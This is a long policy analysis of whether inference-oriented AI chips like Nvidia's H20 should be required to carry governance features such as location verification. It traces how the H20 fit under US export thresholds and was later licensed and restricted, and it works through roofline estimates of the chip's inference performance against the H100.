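# Whether inference-oriented accelerators like the Nvidia H20 should carry governance features

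## Training, inference and what a governance mandate would require

The Nvidia H20 is a data-center chip for artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia announced it for the Chinese market in November 2023, soon after the United States tightened its export controls. For a chip of its generation, it has little arithmetic power but high memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its attached memory. US export thresholds were based on arithmetic power, so the H20 did not need a license until April 2025, when the government began to require one.

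Researchers and legislators have worked on governance features for AI chips, which let a regulator or another outside party check or limit where and how a chip runs. Many of these proposals target the chips used to train the most capable models, and the H20 is poorly suited to that work. But AI developers now put far more computation into running models, partly to get better answers and partly to produce data for further training, and the H20 is much better at this. The question is whether rules that require governance features should cover such chips.

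The H20 is aging. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Washington now allows sales of the stronger H200 to China case by case, although Nvidia has stopped selling it there. The question of whether chips like the H20 should carry governance features is therefore more about the class than about the H20 itself. Here, an H20-class chip means a data-center accelerator with arithmetic power below the 2023 US thresholds and memory bandwidth near that of the leading chips of its generation.

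### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a processor that multiplies and adds large grids of numbers, thousands of operations at a time. A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. To produce text, a computer multiplies the input by these weights in layer after layer. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors, which is why they are called GPUs. Four properties largely determine which tasks an accelerator suits.

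The H20 has low arithmetic speed, the number of multiplications and additions a chip can do per second. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the H20 as a modified H100, Nvidia's flagship of that generation, with fewer working cores.

Memory capacity determines how much of a model fits beside the processor. Data-center accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. *Ban the H20*, an essay by Somala that argues for stopping the chip's export, lists 96 gigabytes of HBM for the H20 and 80 for the H100. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would leave 26 gigabytes free on an H20 and 10 on an H100.

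The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100 has 3.4, according to Somala's figures. Reading the same 70 gigabytes of weights once therefore takes about 18 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 on an H100. The H20 is slightly faster at this task despite having far less arithmetic power.

Links between chips matter because developers train leading models on thousands of connected accelerators, and slow links leave processors waiting for one another's results. Nvidia's A800, an earlier chip for China, differed from the A100 mainly in its link speed, which Nvidia cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

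### Pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. The developer feeds the model a vast body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each next token. Software measures the error, works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights. Because the text already exists, the chips can process many tokens at once. Somala estimates that training typically uses 30 to 50% of their peak arithmetic speed. The chips must also keep exchanging their adjustments. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes fast communication between accelerators as a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale at which leading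 developers worked.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, with no backward pass or weight updates. In the prefill stage, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In the decode stage, it produces output one token at a time, rereading the weights and a stored record of the text so far for each new token. Memory bandwidth often limits decode speed, and Somala estimates that decode uses only about 10% of peak arithmetic speed. Developers once treated inference mainly as what happens after a model is finished. That changed with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Using more computation when a model runs to get better results is called inference scaling.

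Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model receives a task, such as a math problem or a bug in a program, and generates several attempts, known as rollouts. A checking program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Generating rollouts is inference, much of it decode, while adjusting the weights is ordinary training. Because these are different kinds of work, a developer can in principle run them on different chips.

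### What counts as a governance feature

A governance feature is a hardware, firmware or software function on a chip that lets an outside party verify or limit where or how someone uses it. Three examples recur in the proposals:

- Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, for example from the delay of its signed replies to known servers.
- Usage metering counts how much computation a chip has done.
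- Workload attestation provides cryptographic evidence of what a chip has been running.

On their own, these functions supply information and leave the chip working. Other features can restrict its operation. Under the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip would operate only while it held a valid digital license. Some proposals are also much closer to ready than others. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates software-based location checks as a near-term option but finds that on-chip metering and attestation strong enough for regulators still need research and development. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguishes checks on a chip's location, its user and its use, and points out that such checks detect violations but don't enforce compliance; an agency still has to investigate and act.

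The legislation now before the US Congress is broader and less demanding than the phrase "governance features" suggests. In June 2026, Representative Huizenga offered a version of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that leave the country, so that the government can tell whether someone has illegally diverted them. Location checks by signal would meet that definition. Periodic on-site audits might also meet it, as might attestations by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips, and neither needs any function on the chip. The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

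A covered chip is one that a rule requires to carry governance features. Huizenga's text covers products under 3A090 and 4A090, the US export classifications for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, along with some related categories and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items." *The H20 Problem*, a paper by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, places the H20 in lower classifications. Whether an H20-class chip is covered could then depend on how officials interpret the phrase about similar items.

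### Banning a sale, licensing it and attaching conditions

Debate about the H20 often runs together three policies that rest on different judgments.

A ban prohibits exporters from selling a chip to a given destination. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it and two other chip bills to the defense bill.

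Under licensing, the government reviews applications and can approve them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, approved H20 sales to China in August 2025 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. A license requirement can let through many chips, as indicated by the title of Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

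Under a conditional sale, a chip may be exported if it has specified features. The Chip Security Act is similar, except that audits could replace the features. IFP proposes a milder version, in which chips without location checks would face stricter controls in countries that officials suspect of being smuggling hubs. A manufacturer would then gain easier access to those markets by adding location checks.

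To justify a ban, a government has to show that a chip is important enough to withhold. To justify selling the chip on condition that it carries a governance feature, the government also has to show that the feature would reveal or prevent something that matters after delivery. A government can combine the two policies, for instance by banning sales to China and requiring location checks on chips sold elsewhere. Companies can also impose conditions. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits.

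### Three ways to matter at the frontier

The AI frontier consists of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People who say the H20 matters at the frontier may mean any of three things.

They may mean that a developer could train a leading model on such chips alone. This is the most demanding claim, and even IFP, which wanted H20 exports stopped, concedes that the chip is not particularly fast at training. But IFP also suspects that Tencent used H20s to train its model Hunyuan-Large, which would show that the chip can be used for training despite being slow at it.

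Or they may mean that the chips do a necessary part of the training while stronger chips do the rest. The obvious candidates are generating rollouts and synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. "Necessary" is too strong if the developer has other chips to spare, because those could generate the same text.

Finally, they may mean that the chips run leading models at scale, for millions of users or for large numbers of AI agents. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* relies largely on this point, arguing that the H20's price relative to its performance makes it ideal for expanding AI services. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a camp that similarly concluded from the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, that controls should extend to inference chips like the H20.

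What a rule could achieve depends on whether an inference-oriented chip also contributes to training or only runs finished models. O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware mechanisms should target frontier development, because few companies work there and the most dangerous new capabilities appear there first. That argument applies to a chip used for part of a training run, but not obviously to one that only runs finished models. A mandate for the latter would need a different justification, such as the harm that many copies of a capable model could do.

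### The argument for coverage

The case for requiring governance features on H20-class chips has four premises:

1. Inference and rollouts now contribute substantially to frontier capability.
2. H20-class chips do this work well.
3. Governance features would achieve something on such chips.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.

For the first premise, IFP points to synthetic data, reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time, which all use inference. Somala adds that a developer with more inference capacity can run more AI research agents in parallel, and that a small early lead might compound. For the second, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis reported, when the H20 and its two sibling chips were about to enter mass production, that one of the three ran language models over 20% faster than the H100. IFP and Somala both apply the 20% figure to the H20.

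The third premise starts from the United States' limited knowledge of its chips after export, which IFP blames for the growth of smuggling networks. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found location checks by signal more cost-effective than physical inspections, ideally with a small number of inspections in support. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a system of location checks would cost under $1 million over several years. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the bill's measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

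IFP and Somala use the first two premises mainly to argue that the H20 should not go to China at all. A reader could accept everything they say about inference and still prefer an export ban to governance features. Only the third and fourth premises lead to a mandate for features.

### The case against

Opponents can accept that inference has become important and still oppose requiring governance features on inference chips. Inference runs well on small, scattered clusters and on old hardware. Somala estimates that a GPU one generation behind might deliver 60 to 70% of current inference performance. China has large stocks of older Nvidia chips, as well as chips made domestically by Huawei and others, and features on newly exported H20-class chips would not affect any of that capacity. The H20's advantage also depends on software. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the record that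 a model keeps of earlier text by over 90%, which makes arithmetic speed matter more on short and medium-length texts. Frontier training takes place at a handful of companies. Avellar notes that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so on this view it should concentrate on those companies.

Governance features may also have little to detect. If Nvidia sells an H20 to a Chinese company under a US license and the chip sits in that company's data center, location verification would confirm that it is where it should be but would not show what it is doing. Metering and attestation could help show that, but Ansari finds that they are not ready.

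This modest gain would come with drawbacks for every buyer. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that controls which can remotely disable a chip create a single point of failure that hackers would exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns of a different risk from checks that only report location. Because the same chips go to customers in the United States and allied countries, an attacker who broke the mechanism could learn where sensitive government and military chips are. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2026), objects to "blanket mandates" for mechanisms that it considers untested and perhaps infeasible, and expects them to damage trust in American chips abroad. That trust is already low in China, where the government raised security concerns about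 the H20 soon after Washington had approved its sale. A tracking function required by US law would give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips would not carry it.

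## How the H20 stayed below the compute thresholds and was later restricted

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022, and Nvidia has since designed a series of chips to comply with the rules as they changed. One of the first tests used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed those links. In October 2023, BIS dropped that test and relied only on arithmetic performance. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had lower arithmetic performance but kept the fast memory, which the new test did not measure.

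### The 2022 rule and the H800

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that met two thresholds. A chip's arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

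BIS probably combined tests of arithmetic speed and link speed to single out chips suited to large clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later described supercomputers and advanced AI as the concerns behind the 2022 rule, and both depend on many chips that exchange results quickly. A test of arithmetic alone would also have come closer to covering gaming graphics cards, which calculate fast but have slow links. When BIS later dropped the link test, it had to add an exclusion for less powerful chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centers. The link test left out traffic between a chip and its memory, so memory bandwidth did not count under the 2022 rule either.

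The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one of them. It cut the links of the A800 and H800 to 400 gigabytes per second and left their processing speed unchanged. Like the H100, the H800 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of more than 15,800, over three times the threshold. Nvidia could still sell it in China without a license. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service.

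Slower links hinder training, but developers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. In 2023, BIS concluded that some chips not covered by its rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those that were, and it removed the link test. BIS wrote in reply to a public comment that it was keeping this transfer-rate parameter, but the text of 3A090 in the same document omits it. A lower threshold for link speed remains only in 3A991.p, a classification for less sensitive chips.

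Removing the link-speed test brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls. It also meant Nvidia no longer had a reason to slow the links on its next chip for China, the H20. The H20's reported link speed is 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's.

### What the 2023 rule measured

The 2023 rule uses two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) describes how much arithmetic a chip can do:

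TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula contains a 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet speed by the number of bits.

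Multiplying by bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable. An accelerator typically does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is the same for both. If the results differ, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to use the highest. The exporter must also use the speed for dense matrices. Manufacturers often advertise double that speed for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros.

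The specifications reported for the H20 give 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 148 trillion at 16 bits. Either way, its TPP is 2,368:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that all leading chips use, but not the memory stacks. The H20 is a cut-down H100, and the H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters. That gives the H20 a performance density of about 2.9:

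2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.91

BIS added performance density because, under a limit on TPP alone, a manufacturer could sell small chips that each fell below the limit, and a buyer could combine enough of them to match a restricted chip. Small chips with efficient circuits have a high performance density, so the new measure covers them.

The performance density threshold doesn't cover a large chip with most of its arithmetic switched off. Performance density is a chip's arithmetic performance divided by its applicable die area, which includes cores that don't work. The H100 has a density of about 19. Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic to about 15% of the H100's but kept the large die, so the density fell in the same proportion. If Nvidia had built a small die with only the working cores, the density would have stayed near 19 and the H20 would have needed a license. The unused silicon makes the H20 an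 expensive way to buy arithmetic, as BIS presumably intended, but a buyer who mainly wants memory bandwidth loses much less.

### How narrowly the H20 missed

The 2023 rule divides advanced chips into an upper tier, 3A090.a, and a lower tier, 3A090.b. A chip falls into a tier if it meets either of that tier's two tests. The H20 meets none of the four tests, though it narrowly misses two of them.

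| Tier | TPP required | Performance density required | Result for the H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | None | TPP 51% too low |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Density 51% too low |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP 1.3% too low |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density 9% too low |

The H20 came closest to the thresholds in TPP. At 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second instead of 296 trillion, it would have reached a TPP of 2,400 and entered the lower tier. It would also have entered that tier with the same performance on a die of 740 square millimeters, which would have raised its performance density to 3.2.

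These margins are too small to be a coincidence. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), a SemiAnalysis article, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. It appeared on November 9, 2023, eight days before the rule took effect, and Nvidia already had samples of the H20 by then.

The H20 falls below the 3A090 thresholds and into 3A991.p, which starts at 8 trillion operations per second. Chips in that classification need a license only for destinations under anti-terrorism controls, and China is not one of them. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to ordinary Chinese customers without asking BIS for permission or notifying it.

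The lower tier would still have allowed those sales if BIS and other agencies did not object. Under BIS's Notified Advanced Computing license exception, companies could export lower-tier data-center chips to China after giving notice, which the agencies had 25 days to review. By staying just below 2,400, Nvidia avoided this review. BIS also lost a routine source of information about how many such chips were going to China and who was buying them.

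### A rule about training

BIS set these thresholds with training in mind. It said the changes to 3A090 would ensure that the rule controlled chips for AI training, and it justified the lower tier by arguing that a developer with enough money could use such chips to train large-scale systems. It also asked the public how to narrow the thresholds further so that they would cover only chips that raised concerns about large-scale training.

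BIS wrote that China wanted advanced chips for both developing and deploying AI with military uses, such as battlefield decisions and target recognition, but it did not set a separate threshold for deployment. This was reasonable in 2023. Developers had shown less evidence that extra computation at run time could make a model much more capable before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, nearly a year later.

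BIS's early interest in governance features reflected the same assumption. In the 2023 rule, it requested proposals for technical limits that would make a powerful chip unsuitable for training large models, and suggested it could exempt chips with such limits from 3A090. In its example, up to 256 accelerators could communicate quickly with one another, but traffic between the group and the outside world would be limited to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips would identify other members of their group by cryptographic signatures, with the keys stored in tamper-proof hardware.

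Such a limit would seriously hamper a training run across thousands of chips but would hardly affect inference on a model that fits within the group. At about four bytes per token, one gigabyte per second is enough to transmit 250 million tokens per second, far more than 256 accelerators could generate.

BIS did consider memory for other purposes. In the 2023 rule, it told chip factories to treat an order from a Chinese company as a warning sign if the design had high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. In 2024, BIS restricted sales of the memory itself to China because Chinese manufacturers needed it for their own AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the memory separately could still buy the H20, which included 96 gigabytes of it.

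### The April 2025 letter

BIS can require a license from a single company by sending it a letter, without amending its published rules, and it did so with Nvidia in April 2025. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing on April 15 that the government had informed it of the requirement on April 9 and had said on April 14 that it would last indefinitely. Nvidia needed a license to sell China its H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD also needed a license for its MI308, a comparable chip for the Chinese market.

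This was the first time the US government had restricted an AI processor for its memory bandwidth. The filing did not give exact limits. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that chips for China could now have at most 1.7 to 1.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, less than half the H20's 4.0.

According to Nvidia's filing, the government restricted the chips because they might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. Both criteria fit that reason, since a supercomputer needs fast links and memory bandwidth limits many scientific calculations. The memory criterion also fits the concern about inference that IFP and others were raising, but the reason given in the filing does not refer to inference. The distinction between a supercomputer and a large AI data center was already unclear. In 2023 BIS had asked the public whether its definition of a supercomputer would increasingly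 cover commercial data centers.

The letter changed who needed a license but not how BIS classified the H20, which still fell below the thresholds of 3A090.

Nvidia warned investors that the requirement would lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. The charge for the quarter was $4.5 billion, less than it had warned, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth.

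Nvidia again started to redesign. The Congressional Research Service describes plans for the B30, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation that would replace HBM with GDDR7, a slower type of memory found in graphics cards. In its 2022 and 2023 redesigns, Nvidia had kept the memory and reduced other capabilities, but this time it had to change the memory.

### The reversal and Beijing's response

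The restriction lasted about three months. In mid-July 2025, Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licenses for the H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* calls the change a quiet reversal of policy.

Officials gave several reasons for allowing H20 sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade agreement under which China would resume supplying rare-earth magnets. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, warned that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei. In August, President Trump described the H20 as obsolete.

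None of these reasons addressed the concern about supercomputers that the government had raised in April. The H20 was weak in arithmetic, which the 2023 rule already measured, but not in memory or interconnect, which were the grounds for the April restriction. The argument about dependence on American technology doesn't require the chip to be weak. On that view, the United States gains more from keeping Chinese customers than it loses by supplying them.

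When BIS approved H20 sales in August, it cleared AMD's MI308 on the same terms. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two possible legal problems with the government's 15% share. The US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees to consider or issue export licenses. Some former officials objected that Washington was exchanging national security decisions for revenue and trade concessions, which it had previously refused to do.

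Chinese regulators then did much of what the April restriction had been meant to do by raising security concerns about the H20 and discouraging companies from buying it. They also effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In September, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of an acquisition the regulator approved in 2020. Those terms require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, which makes it easier for them to stockpile when they expect new US controls.

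H20 sales did not recover. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter when the April letter arrived.

### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same arithmetic power as the H100, which is more than six times that of the H20, and its memory is faster than that of either chip. Allowing these sales would make it hard for the government to argue that the H20 was too powerful to sell.

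Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government began to consider applications for the H200 one by one, subject to security conditions, and set a 25% tariff on eligible chips. Nvidia had to bring these chips into the United States from the factory in Taiwan before sending them to China. Collecting the money as an import tariff avoids, at least in form, the objection that the government's 15% share of H20 sales was a tax on exports.

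The U.S. government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. House committee records list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Reuters found that the four Chinese companies highlighted in the committee's report are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

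The records carry the label "Approved, not shipped." *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that more buyers had licenses but deliveries were still negligible. Reuters reported that by early November, around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. By then, Beijing, which wants to reduce the country's dependence on US technology, was a bigger obstacle to these sales than Washington.

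Chinese companies can also get computing power without importing chips, by renting it from data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on this problem in 2023. On November 15, 2026, it announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions in this way (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

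The rule took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced computing items used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. In the 2023 rule, "advanced computing items" meant 3A090, 4A090 and related classifications. If BIS still uses the term that way, these requirements also don't cover chips below the 2023 thresholds.

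On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-center chips to China. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended October 25 but included none in its forecast. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. The chair of Nvidia's board, Harvey Jones, spoke more generally of national security "making major changes in our marketplace," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). By early December, Nvidia had not announced that sales would resume.

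## What high memory bandwidth lets a low-compute chip do

People who argue for putting governance features on H20-class chips assume that these chips run models well. Critics of H20 exports have often made the stronger claim that the H20 outperforms even the H100 at inference. Twenty former national security officials and other experts said so in a 2025 open letter to the Commerce Department, as The Decoder reported. The usual figure for this advantage is over 20%, as reported by Patel and colleagues.

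That figure is about right for a chip that generates text for a few users at a time, but badly wrong for one that serves hundreds of short requests together or reads long prompts, where the H100 is three to seven times faster than the H20.

### Prefill, decode and batching

In prefill, the chip loads each layer's weights from memory once and applies them to every token of the prompt, so with a 4,000-token prompt it uses each load 4,000 times. The arithmetic then takes much longer than the loading. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that prefill used only about 20 to 30% of the available memory bandwidth.

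Each layer also computes two short lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model uses these to draw on earlier text when it processes later tokens, in a step called attention. The chip compares the new token with every earlier key to score how relevant each earlier token is, then averages the values, weighted by those scores. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software keeps them in memory, in what is called the key-value cache.

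During decode, the chip reads all the weights and the whole cache to generate one new token, so its arithmetic units spend most of each step waiting for data.

Operators reduce this waste by batching, or processing several requests in the same step. The chip loads the weights once for the whole batch, so a batch of 32 yields 32 tokens per load. Batching doesn't reduce the cache reads for each request, because each has its own cache. Large batches also lengthen each step, so every user's text appears more slowly. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between speed for each user and cost per token. A company selling fast answers will choose smaller batches than one generating text overnight.

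### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate the fastest speed a chip could reach on a task:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

A task with few operations per byte is memory-bound, and faster arithmetic would not speed it up. A task with many is compute-bound. The two limits meet at the chip's ridge point, its peak arithmetic speed divided by its bandwidth. For 8-bit numbers:

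H20: 296 trillion operations per second ÷ 4.0 trillion bytes per second = 74 operations per byte

H100: 1,979 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 591 operations per byte

Below 74 operations per byte, both chips are memory-bound and the H20 is faster. Above 74, the H20's throughput stays at its maximum while the H100's keeps rising, matching the H20's at about 88 operations per byte and reaching its own maximum at 591.

Nvidia's mainstream chips have been moving away from the H20's low ratio of compute to memory bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the H100 has a higher ridge point than the A100, so bandwidth limits a larger share of decode on the newer chip. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic throughput to satisfy the 2023 export rule, which also brought the chip's ratio much closer to what decode needs.

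### A 70-billion-parameter model on both chips

Take again a model with 70 billion weights in 8-bit form, and ignore the cache for now. A chip serving one user has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights for every token:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

The H20 is 19% faster, which is simply the ratio of the two bandwidths.

Each further request in the batch adds a token per step without lengthening the step, until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. The H20 reads the weights in 17.5 milliseconds. Each token requires 140 billion operations (a multiplication and an addition for every weight), which take 0.47 milliseconds. The H20 therefore becomes compute-bound at a batch of 37, and adding more requests doesn't raise its total output above about 2,100 tokens per second.

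The H100 takes longer to read the weights, 20.9 milliseconds, but needs only 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic per token. It overtakes the H20 at a batch size of about 44 and becomes compute-bound at about 295. At that point it produces about 14,100 tokens per second, 6.7 times the H20's maximum.

The same 6.7-fold gap appears in prefill, where a single long prompt is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Not counting attention, a 4,096-token prompt takes at least 1.9 seconds on one H20 and 0.3 seconds on one H100.

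Real systems fall short of these ceilings by different amounts. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user decode on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The L4, a small Nvidia chip with slow memory, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27%. A likely reason is that fixed delays, which faster memory doesn't shorten, take up much of each step when a fast chip runs a small model. The study did not include the H20, but the H20's memory is about as fast as the H100's, so its 19% advantage would probably shrink on models of that size. On a 70-billion-parameter model, reading the weights takes about ten times as long, so the delays matter less.

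### Adding the cache

The cache can be large. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B needs 327,680 bytes of cache for each token of context in 16-bit form. An 8-bit cache is half that size, so a request with 8,192 tokens of context takes up 1.3 gigabytes and one with 131,072 tokens takes up 21.5 gigabytes.

The memory left after loading the model's weights limits how many requests a chip can handle at once. An H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for 19 requests of 8,192 tokens each, and an H100 has 10, enough for seven. At those batch sizes the roofline limits are about 800 tokens per second for the H20 and 300 for the H100, a much bigger advantage than 20%. But the gap is this large because the model barely fits on one H100. Operators usually split large models across several chips, often the eight in a server, which leaves the H100s plenty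 of free memory.

Reading the cache also takes time, and the H20 keeps its advantage there. In Llama 3 70B, eight attention heads (parts of the model that each look back at the text separately) share every stored key and value, so the chip performs about 16 operations per byte of 8-bit cache. That is far below both ridge points, and larger batches don't raise it because each request has its own cache. As contexts grow, reading the cache takes up more of each step, and the H20 does this 19% faster.

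The following table gives the H20's decode speed as a multiple of the H100's in eight-chip servers. Decode time is the sum of the roofline times for weights and cache, excluding communication between chips.

| Context per request | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 1.19 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 32,768 tokens | 1.19 | 1.06 | Does not fit on either server |

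At a context length of 32,768 tokens, the H100 becomes faster than the H20 only at a batch size of about 98, and the H100 server runs out of memory at about 106. Beyond roughly 51,000 tokens, the H20 is faster at every batch size.

For a model like Llama 3 70B, the claim that the H20 has a 20% advantage over the H100 holds for decode with small batches or long contexts. Higher bandwidth explains a margin of about 19%, and anything much above that has to come from the H20's larger memory capacity. The claim fails for prefill and for decode when an operator batches many short requests together, which is often the cheapest way to run a model.

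### How the model's design changes the result

Long contexts favor the H20 only if attention needs few operations per byte of cache. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache but needs many operations per byte. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese developer StepFun, puts the figure at 512 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 32 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The H20's ridge point is 74 operations per byte, so DeepSeek-V3's attention is compute-bound on it even for a single user, and a longer context adds more of the work that the H20 does slowly.

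StepFun turned these differences into costs, assuming that each chip runs at its theoretical limit. It used hourly rental prices of $2.00 for the H800, $0.80 for the H20 and an estimated $0.67 for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the H100. Adding StepFun's figures for attention and for the rest of the model gives these costs per million output tokens:

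| Model and context | H800 | H20 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, 8K tokens | $0.14 | $0.08 | $0.12 |
| Qwen3 235B, 32K tokens | $0.54 | $0.21 | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8K tokens | $0.07 | $0.16 | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32K tokens | $0.21 | $0.50 | $0.44 |

The H20 is the cheapest of the three chips for Qwen3 but the most expensive for DeepSeek-V3, more expensive than even the 910B. This counts against the argument that DeepSeek's success made the H20 more dangerous, because the models that made DeepSeek famous are among those that suit the chip least.

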